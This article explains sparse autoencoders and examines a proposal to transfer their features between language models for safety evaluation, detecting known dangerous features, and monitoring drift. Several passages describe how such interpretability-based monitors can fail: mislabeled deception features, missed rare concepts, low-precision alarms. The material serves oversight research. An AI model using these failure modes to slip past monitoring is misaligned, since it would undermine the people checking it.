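# Sparse autoencoders in the safety evaluation of new AI models: feature transfer, comparison with known dangerous features, and drift monitoring

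## Sparse autoencoders and the three proposed safety uses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a few active units drawn from a set of thousands or millions. People can often say what a unit responds to. Early examples from small language models included units for DNA sequences and for legal terminology. This makes SAEs attractive to safety evaluators who want to examine a new model's internals as well as test its answers. But each analysis applies to only one model, so evaluators must train an SAE and interpret its units again for the next. Krampis, Williams-King and Chanin (2026), in *Geometric Feature Invariance in SAEs*, propose transferring the results from model to model. They expect this to speed up the evaluation of new models, expose hazardous capabilities early by comparison with known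 dangerous cases, and show when a model changes in deployment.

### Activations and superposition

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries, so an activation is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. Most work on SAEs assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so the further an activation extends along the direction for legal language, for example, the more strongly that concept is present.

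Each layer of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it could represent at most 2,304 concepts if every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others. The limit is much higher if directions may overlap slightly, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. When a model uses this extra room to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, this is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied it in 2022 in toy models whose inputs were mostly zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the same set-up and their measure of interference, the degree to which two directions fail to be perpendicular.

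A short formula shows why a model can afford the interference. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of concept directions $c_j$, each of length one and each present with strength $a_j$. Measuring $x$ along the direction of concept $i$ gives

$$c_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(c_j \cdot c_i).$$

The first term is the strength we want to know, and the sum is interference. Any concept absent from the token has $a_j = 0$ and drops out of the sum, and most concepts are absent from most tokens. Rare concepts can therefore share dimensions with little interference, while frequent or important ones tend to get cleaner directions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed 16,384 artificial concept directions in 768 dimensions. Each direction overlapped with its closest neighbour by about 0.15 on average, on a scale where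 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. They estimate that a billion concepts would crowd a model of Gemma-2-2B's size to a similar degree.

Superposition also gave researchers a reason to stop interpreting models through neurons, the individual units of their hidden layers. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and used learned dictionaries instead. That reasoning is now in dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic examples, and estimated from preliminary audits of one language model that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations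 in a single model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, though they grant that some neurons do mix unrelated meanings. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. The share of neurons needed per token fell as models grew, but the number needed rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

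If Cammarata is right, an SAE provides one possible set of terms for describing a model, and perhaps an unnecessary one. It would still be difficult to transfer a description from one model to another, because neuron numbering, like SAE feature numbering, does not match between separately trained models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, a rule that enforces sparsity, and a decoder. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, the rule is TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

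$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the activation $x$ and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one score per unit. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives $z$. The decoder has one direction per unit, stored as a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. It multiplies each direction by its unit's score in $z$, sums the results and adds $b$ back to produce $\hat{x}$, the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. A feature is a unit together with its direction and its score on each token, and the dictionary is the full set of directions. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset over a very large number of tokens to reduce the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Older SAEs don't use TopK and instead add a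 penalty on the total size of the scores, which also pulls all active scores towards zero.

In a two-dimensional example with three features, the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same directions with no offset, and $k = 1$. For the activation (3.4, 3.7), the encoder computes the scores 3.4, 3.7 and 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5.0. TopK keeps only the largest, 5.0. The decoder returns 5.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 4.0), which differs from the activation by 0.4 on one axis and 0.3 on the other, so the loss is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

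With $k = 2$ and a suitably trained encoder, the first two features could rebuild the same activation exactly, as 3.4 times one plus 3.7 times the other. The researcher's choice of $k$ therefore changes whether the activation appears to contain one concept or two.

SAEs are attractive for safety work mainly because researchers don't have to specify which concepts to look for, so an SAE may reveal something that nobody thought to test. The drawback is that SAEs have to be large and need a lot of training data. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Large SAEs also tend to have many dead features, which never become active. In their experiments, up to 90 percent of features were dead without countermeasures. With an extra loss term that reactivates dead features and a better initialization of the encoder, 7 percent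 were dead in the largest SAE.

### What explained variance measures

Researchers usually report the quality of reconstruction as explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than answering with the mean every time. If the loss of 0.25 above were typical, and activations lay at an average squared distance of 5 from their mean, the explained variance would be 0.95.

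A high score means that the dictionary can rebuild most of the activity, but it doesn't measure how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on a common measure that compares this damage with the damage from deleting the activations altogether. Rare concepts are especially easy to lose, because omitting a concept that occurs on one token in a hundred thousand barely changes the average error or the score.

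Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features match concepts the model uses. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited features and $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a separate feature to every point in the space, without explaining anything. Practical SAEs have a milder form of this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one Gemma-2-2B configuration only 2 percent of the features strictly matched the reference's. After 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

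Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with one component held at or near random values. In one variant, each feature direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. This left some room to learn, but far less than ordinary training does, and these SAEs still explained 94 percent as much variance as SAEs trained without the constraint. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the true feature directions, three of four SAE designs recovered fewer than a tenth of them while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

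### Labels and steering

A trained feature is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. To check the label, they give it to a language model along with new passages and count how often the model correctly predicts where the feature will be active. The cost adds up over millions of features. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who study features for safety-related concepts, call it "prohibitively high", and it is one of the main reasons to want labels that can be reused on later models.

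Labels can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because it covered every case in which the feature was active, although it also covered many in which it was not. They expect this kind of error to get worse as SAEs grow and features become more specific. In a safety evaluation, evaluators could mistake a feature that responds only to a narrow turn of phrase for a detector of deception. The scores also distinguish poorly between good and bad dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.87 for their partly random SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs, like several other methods, can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

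A label describes the text that makes a feature active. Steering tests whether the feature also affects what the model does. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, lets the model continue and observes how its output changes. In the two-dimensional example, adding 2 units of the third feature moves the activation from (3.4, 3.7) to (4.6, 5.3). If turning up a feature labelled "refusal" makes the model refuse more often and turning it down makes the model refuse less often, that is evidence for the label that passages alone cannot provide.

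But steering often has side effects. The third feature's direction overlaps with the other two, so the same push also raised their scores, from 3.4 to 4.6 and from 3.7 to 5.3. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports side effects in a real model. Turning up refusal features made the model harder to trick into answering harmful requests, including over several turns of conversation, but lowered its performance on a range of benchmarks, even for harmless inputs. Steering also provides little evidence about whether the dictionary has found the model's own concepts. In a test of changing one attribute of a thing without changing its others, the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did as well as the trained ones, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

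### The proposal

Krampis and colleagues want to spare evaluators most of this work. There is demand for quick results. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which for years aimed to decompose its models fully, has turned towards safety research that can produce results sooner.

The first proposed use is rapid evaluation "without restarting interpretability analysis from scratch". An evaluator who has labelled the features of one model would apply the labels, or the directions behind them, to its successor. This works only if the features keep their meaning in the new model and confirming that they do takes less work than a fresh analysis.

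Early detection would work by comparing a new model's features with "known dangerous configurations". Krampis and colleagues do not define the phrase, but it could reasonably mean a feature, a set of features or a pattern of feature change that someone has already linked to harmful behaviour or capability in some model. The comparison can give early warning only if the same danger produces similar configurations in different models, harmless models contain nothing similar, and the configurations are visible before ordinary testing would reveal the danger.

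For monitoring, they propose tracking "feature drift" across deployment contexts, but they don't define this term either. It most naturally means a change in a feature's activity or direction between two versions of a model, though feature activity also changes in a model with fixed weights when its users start asking different things. Tracking drift is useful for monitoring only if changes that matter for safety can be distinguished from the effects of routine updates, shifts in the input and measurement noise.

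They add a fourth benefit, which is overseeing model families too large to analyse one model at a time. This would work only if findings from a few models in a family also held for those nobody has examined.

All of this rests on what Krampis and colleagues call their key assumption: "Geometric feature similarity is both necessary and sufficient for interpretability transfer." Geometry here means the arrangement of feature directions. Two separately trained models have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions, so an evaluator cannot simply look up a direction from one model in the other. But the angles among a group of features might be the same in both, or some transformation might map one arrangement onto the other. An evaluator who reuses an old label for the feature in the matching place in a new model relies on similarity being sufficient. If similarity is also necessary,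 an evaluator who finds no match for a dangerous feature can conclude that the old interpretation does not apply, but not that the model is harmless.

The experiments do not test the assumption or any of the uses. Krampis and colleagues built one synthetic model, a program that generates artificial activations from 512 known directions in 128 dimensions. They arranged 148 of the directions in trees and named them after entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. For example, "data poisoning" heads a tree of more specific techniques. Each child direction is a weighted mix of its parent's direction and a perpendicular one, which sets the exact angle between parent and child. They trained one SAE on the output and compared its features with the known directions. The SAE explained 97 percent of the variance, but its features were also active on many tokens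 where the matching concept was absent.

A single model cannot be used to test feature transfer, which requires a second model, or drift monitoring, which requires a later version. The names from the attack catalogue are attached to arbitrary directions, so there is no dangerous capability for a comparison to detect. An earlier outline of the project, *From Analogous Features to Transferable Interpretability* (2026), included a plan to validate the approach on pairs of real language models. Krampis and colleagues write that synthetic benchmarks test "necessary but insufficient conditions" for safety work, and they recommend a second stage of validation on real models' activations.

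## When two models can be said to share a feature

Krampis and colleagues assume that geometric similarity is both necessary and sufficient for carrying an interpretation from one model to another. Testing this assumption requires defining what it means for two models to have the same feature. Researchers use "same feature" in at least four senses, and two features can be the same in one sense but different in another.

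### Four meanings of "the same feature"

In the most direct sense, two models share a feature when a feature in one is active on the same tokens as a feature in the other. A researcher gives both models the same text, records each feature's strength on every token, and computes the correlation between the two lists. If the correlation is high, a label such as "legal language" fits both features about equally well.

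Two models can also be said to share a feature if it has similar relations to the other features in each model. For example, the feature for "king" might lie close to the one for "queen" and far from the one for "enzyme" in both models. This comparison uses only angles or distances within each model, so the models' axes don't have to match.

Researchers can also learn a map, usually a matrix, that converts one model's activations into the other's. They then count two features as the same if the map sends one feature's direction to the other's. Model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, depends on such a map.

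Finally, two features may have the same effect, so that steering with either one changes its model's behaviour in the same way. Safety evaluators care most about this, and it takes the most work to establish, because they have to intervene in both models.

None of these guarantees the others. Suppose two models each have a feature that activates on requests for help with a weapon. In one model the feature leads to a refusal, and in the other it helps retrieve the relevant chemistry. The features activate on the same tokens and would get the same label, but amplifying them would have opposite effects.

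A map can also fit two models' features when the features are related differently in each model. For example, if one model has feature directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the matrix whose columns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) maps the first pair exactly onto the second. Yet the angle between the features is 90 degrees in the first model and about 53 degrees in the second. Such a matrix exists for any number of directions, as long as none of them is a combination of the others. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a matrix could map up to 2,304 such directions exactly onto any partners a researcher chose, including the wrong ones. A map is evidence of shared features only if it also works on features that the researcher did not use to fit it.

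### The geometric assumption in two dimensions

Suppose model A has a deception feature that points along (1, 0) and a courtesy feature that points along (0, 1). Model B has learned the same two concepts, but its directions are rotated by a quarter turn, so deception points along (0, 1) and courtesy along (−1, 0). The cosine similarity of two unit vectors is their dot product, which is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for the two deception features and 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 0 for the two courtesy features. By this measure, neither feature resembles its counterpart. But the relation between deception and courtesy is the same in both models. The two features are perpendicular and √2 apart, and a single quarter turn maps both of model A's directions onto model B's.

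Model C has the same two directions as model A, but in C (1, 0) stands for courtesy and (0, 1) for deception. Any calculation that uses only the directions gives identical results for A and C, so geometric similarity is not enough to show that two models share a feature. An evaluator who copied A's labels to C because the geometry matched would flag the courtesy feature as deceptive and miss the actual deception feature. The evaluator could discover the mistake only by examining the text on which the features are active or by running a steering experiment.

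Larger dictionaries give an evaluator more pairwise similarities to use in matching features. If three features have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, only one way of matching them to a second model preserves all three numbers. But this depends on large, reliable differences in angle, and closely related features tend to have similar angles to everything else. The synthetic model of Krampis and colleagues has this property by construction, so features under the same parent have rows in a table of similarities that are hard to tell apart. These cases may matter most for safety, since a feature for describing a fraud and one for planning a fraud could well be this closely related.

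Whether geometric similarity is necessary depends on the kind of similarity. If it means cosines between counterparts, models A and B are a counterexample, because every label transfers although the cosines are zero. If it means relations between features within a model, a counterexample is a model D in which deception points along (1, 0) and courtesy along (0.6, 0.8), with both active on the same tokens as in A. The angle between them has changed, but the labels still describe the right text. If it means similarity up to some linear map, two features that point along different lines always meet the condition, so it rules nothing out. With thousands more features than dimensions, the condition can fail, and how often features that are active on the same tokens also have matching geometry is an empirical question.

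### How Lan and colleagues compared feature spaces

Lan, Torr and colleagues expected SAEs trained on different models to learn different individual features but arrange them in similar ways (*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

They began by pairing features. They ran the same web text through both models, about 30,000 tokens for the small Pythia research models and 22,500 for Google's Gemma models. They then correlated each feature of one SAE with every feature of the other and paired it with the most strongly correlated one.

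They then dropped features whose five strongest examples included punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding. They also dropped pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common and pairs in which several features had the same partner. In most experiments, they removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1 as well. About 20 percent of pairs typically remained in the main comparisons.

They then stacked the remaining feature directions into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Row $i$ of $X$ is a feature's direction in one model, and row $i$ of $Y$ is its partner's direction in the other. The matrices have the same number of rows but can have different numbers of columns, because the models' dimensions can differ. They compared the matrices using two measures that don't change when either model's axes are rotated.

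The first is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It splits each matrix into its main directions of variation,

$$X = U_X S_X V_X^{\top}, \qquad Y = U_Y S_Y V_Y^{\top},$$

and keeps only the columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$ that belong to the largest values in $S_X$ and $S_Y$. It then looks for weights $a$ and $b$ that give the highest correlation

$$\rho = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}\,(U_X a,\; U_Y b).$$

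The weights $a$ give each feature in one model a position along an axis, and $b$ does the same in the other model. A high $\rho$ means paired features have similar positions. The method then finds further axes, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the mean of the top correlations.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead. It computes the distance between every two features within each model and asks whether the two models rank these distances in the same order:

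$$D^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{Spearman}\big(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\big) \ \text{over all } i < j.$$

Here $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$, and Spearman's coefficient is a correlation between ranks. SVCCA can give a high score when one space is a stretched or sheared version of the other, as in the example with the 53-degree angle. RSA is stricter, because stretching changes which features are close together.

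To find out what scores chance would produce, Lan and colleagues re-paired the features at random many times, recomputing both measures each time. They counted the similarity as statistically meaningful if fewer than 5 percent of the random pairings scored as high as the real one.

Almost all layer pairs in the Pythia and Gemma comparisons passed, excluding each model's first layer, and middle layers matched best. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195, against 0.009 and 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version had an SVCCA score of 0.84 and an RSA score of 0.25 at layer 12, with about half the pairs kept after filtering. Meta's closely related Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B had an SVCCA score of only 0.3 at layer 25, even though the filters kept only 7 percent of pairs.

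The gap between the two measures is just as wide within groups of related concepts. These are the scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m:

| Concept group | Feature pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
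| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Every group scored higher than its shuffled version on both measures. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, however, the countries group scored 0.39 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are good evidence that features with matching activity also have related geometry, and that a linear map could capture much of the relation. Distances match far less well. A rank correlation of 0.195 means that the order of distances in one Gemma model accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the order in the other (0.195² ≈ 0.04). Krampis and colleagues look for geometric patterns that stay the same across models, and RSA, which gave the low scores, is the measure closer to that idea.

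Matching activity doesn't guarantee a high SVCCA score either. Lan and colleagues report that pairs with a mean activation correlation of about 0.6 can score as low as 0.03. In one Pythia comparison, removing the pairs with shared partners raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

The procedure also can't solve the problem of models A and C, because it pairs features by activity before comparing their geometry. The shuffled pairs show that the pairing matters, but not what score would make it safe to reuse a label. Finding that score would require testing whether labels or steering effects carry over more reliably where the scores are higher, which Lan and colleagues did not do.

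### What the comparison leaves out

The scores describe only the minority of features that survived the filters. Dropping features without a partner is reasonable, since nobody expects every feature to have one. The rule about punctuation is riskier. Lan and colleagues describe two features that are both active on exclamation marks, one after a name and the other after a verb about eating. Their strongest tokens look identical, but the features may represent different things. They suggest that a model can gather information about the preceding words at a punctuation mark. If so, the filter may remove features that summarize what a whole sentence is about, possibly including one for a harmful request.

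The filter also strongly affects the result. One comparison used two SAEs trained from different random starting points on a one-layer model trained on children's stories. Dropping the pairs active on full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. Dropping pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens instead left it at 0.73.

Rare features are also likely to be missing because the sample is small. A concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 will probably not occur in a sample of 30,000 tokens, so there is no activity to correlate. Ordinary web text also contains little that would activate features for hazardous capabilities. The study therefore gives little information about whether the features a safety evaluator most wants to transfer have counterparts.

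The pairing step requires the two models to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because otherwise their activations don't line up token by token. This restricted Lan and colleagues to closely related models, such as two sizes of Pythia or two generations of Gemma. They also tried pairing features by meaning alone, which would avoid the restriction, but this worked well only in some cases. An evaluator can't rely on these scores to compare a new developer's model with features catalogued in another developer's model.

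### Agreement between SAEs trained on one model

If a feature from one model has no match in another, the models may really differ, or the two SAEs may have divided up similar activity in different ways. Training several SAEs on the same model shows how large the second effect can be.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. All nine received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with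 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two of these SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. About 35 percent of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Agreement rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew or as more features were active at once. It was higher for older SAEs that use a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs.

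Some of the unmatched features look useful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 87 percent accuracy. The closest feature paired with it by the matching in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. If the country-name feature had been a dangerous one in a reference catalogue, an evaluator using the second SAE would have reported it as absent from the model in which it was found.

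A threshold of 0.7 is well above chance, but average similarity scores are harder to interpret because they are above zero even for random dictionaries. A common score finds the most similar feature in one SAE for each feature in the other, then averages these best cosines. With many random directions to choose from, the best match will be somewhat close. The null baseline, which is the average expected when there is no real similarity, is therefore roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m / d}$ for $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, or about 0.16 for 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions.

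In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a more exact version of this baseline and used it to follow SAEs through training. On a small model that had learned modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the data), when agreement between SAEs with different seeds was still no better than random. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the baseline. On one layer of Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline with enough training. Resetting inactive features briefly raised agreement to 0.888, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets.

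*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes the same lag. After short training, reconstruction could look finished while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 percent of the random baseline. More training made the decoder directions more similar, but agreement in the features' activity and function improved more slowly. Similar directions at one stage of training are therefore not enough to show that two features are active on the same tokens or have the same effect.

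Two SAEs can also look more similar than they otherwise would because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that this is true of all SAEs in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Lan and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs to compare Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. Those two SAEs also have the same size, so the shared seed may account for part of the similarity. This is a serious concern because SAE directions can stay close to their starting values. When Korznikov and colleagues checked an SAE after 5 percent of its training, most decoder directions had barely moved, even though explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training.

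### Matching spaces without matching features

Defenders of SAEs can reply that two dictionaries may describe the same region of activation space with different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

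Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for unstable features being less active. Labels for unstable features often described word fragments, while labels for stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features were a good approximation of those in another.

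Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They generated 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, of which 80 could point anywhere and 20 lay in one two-dimensional plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe activity in a plane about equally well.

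Ghosh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will, as the data grow, end up with the same features as one trained on all of it. Among other things, training must come close to the best possible solution, and there must be only one best solution, apart from the order of the features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to training that settles in different local optima. The plane example suggests that there may also be several equally good solutions, in which case better training alone would not remove the disagreement. In GPT-2, the unstable fraction was still about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens of training.

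The reply supports the transfer of whole regions better than the transfer of labelled features. An evaluator who knows only that a dangerous feature lies somewhere in a shared region doesn't know which direction to monitor. The region is also large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy about 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or some 450 to 500. Evaluators also can't safely ignore unstable features just because they have little effect on average prediction, since averages hide the effects of rare concepts.

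Better methods may reduce how much SAE dictionaries vary between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and built new dictionaries from them, with almost no loss of explained variance. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder's single matrix multiplication with a separate search for the best sparse description of each activation. In experiments on language and vision models, the resulting dictionaries were more consistent across seeds than those of existing SAEs.

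Consistency between SAEs doesn't show that their features are correct. Two SAEs whose decoder directions were fixed at the same random values would match perfectly on those directions without having learned any of them, so a reproducible dictionary still has to do better than a random one.

### Trained dictionaries against partly random ones

Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison with their partly random SAEs. Some versions had an encoder or decoder fixed entirely at random values. In another, the feature directions had to stay near their random starting points. That version did as well as trained SAEs at changing single attributes, yet it has almost no chance of containing a given concept's true direction. The probability that any of its 73,728 features could reach a direction unrelated to those starting points in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

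If features worked in groups, as the defenders reply, trained SAEs should clearly outperform partly random ones when a test uses several features at once. Korznikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the five features that best predicted a concept, and the best partly random SAEs came within 3 to 8 percent of the trained ones. But five features are a small group, so this is only weak evidence about regions with hundreds of dimensions.

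Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on single-feature classification and on changing attributes. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with fully fixed decoder directions scored about 0.56 at changing attributes, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

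Comparisons across seeds and models may be better at separating real structure from artefacts. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the fraction of stable features collapsed, although automatic labelling could still give those features high scores. Lan and colleagues found very little similarity between SAEs trained on Pythia-70m and on a version of it with random weights. However, they trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, which weakens this control. With so little training, even two SAEs for the same layer of the normal model had an average SVCCA score of 0.376.

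A concept's frequency also affects whether an SAE can recover it. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data in which some concepts were much more common than others, and all four recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. TopK did best, recovering 43 percent of the true directions. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another design, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of 3,200. In the more realistic setting, where frequencies are uneven, the SAEs mostly missed rare concepts, which are also the hardest to catch by other means.

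### A test with known concepts

Krampis and colleagues used a synthetic experiment to test an earlier step in the argument, whether an SAE's features are active when the matching concepts are present. They matched each feature to the closest known direction and compared the activity of the two.

Recall averaged 0.78, so when a concept was present, its feature was active 78 percent of the time. Precision was 0.37, so when a feature was active, its concept was present 37 percent of the time. If such a feature were used as an alarm for a dangerous concept, it would miss about one case in five, and nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false. An explained variance of 97 percent and closeness in direction did not ensure that features were active on the right tokens.

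Much of the low precision follows from the sparsity setting. The synthetic model had an average of 2.7 concepts active at a time, but Krampis and colleagues let the SAE use an average of 15 features. If each concept had one feature, at most 2.7 of those 15 could be correct, which is 18 percent. The reported precision is higher, probably because it is averaged over features, so a rarely active feature counts as much as a frequently active one. The extra features help reconstruction because they can correct small errors, but they activate when their concepts are absent. Krampis and colleagues chose this setting knowing that it would favour recall over precision.

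Their second explanation is that a child concept with a cosine of 0.65 to its parent is only about 49 degrees away from it, so the encoder has difficulty distinguishing the parent alone, the child alone and both together. Both explanations are plausible, but one run with one setting can't separate them. Repeating the experiment with about three active features, to match the data, would show how much of the error remains. That correction isn't possible on a real language model, because nobody knows how many concepts are active on a token.

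## Reusing a dictionary to evaluate a new model faster

In arguing for rapid evaluation, Krampis and colleagues assume that interpreting a dictionary takes a lot of work, that much of the interpretation also applies to the new model, that the reused features keep their meaning there, and that confirming this takes less work than starting again.

How well the premises hold depends on how closely the two models are related. Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning, or further training, a base model that has only learned to predict text. The chat model keeps the base model's layers and dimensions, so an evaluator can try the old SAE unchanged. A larger model has more dimensions, so the evaluator first needs a map between the two activation spaces. Evaluators can also drop most of the dictionary and reuse only a classifier built on its features.

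### What there is to save

Developers have begun to train SAEs for their own models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, is a public collection of SAEs covering every layer of seven models. For Qwen3-8B alone, the SAEs have about 64,000 features for each of 36 layers, or more than 2 million features to label. Six of the seven models are base models, so anyone examining their chat versions has to reuse a dictionary or train a new one.

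Evaluators don't always need all the feature labels, however. The Qwen team built a detector for toxic text without labeling any features first. They took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples in each language and counted how often each feature was active in the two groups. They kept the few features with the largest difference and flagged any new text that activated one of them. On English text, the detector scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

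If the new model has its own SAE, an evaluator with good examples of a danger can therefore repeat the search there without transferring any features. Reusing a dictionary saves more time when examples are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to search the whole dictionary for something unexpected.

### Running an old SAE on a fine-tuned model

Running an old SAE unchanged requires access to the new model's activations and some text to run through the model, but no training. In early experiments in 2024, researchers trained SAEs on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B and on the same layer of their chat versions. On the chat models' activations, the base models' SAEs preserved the chat models' predictions almost as well as the chat models' own SAEs did. The exceptions were unusually large activations, mostly at the start of a text. These made up less than 1 percent of activations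 but caused such large errors that the researchers excluded them from most tests. The method failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual.

The same researchers then trained the base Mistral SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model. It reached about the quality of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. This time they did not exclude the large activations. They did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret.

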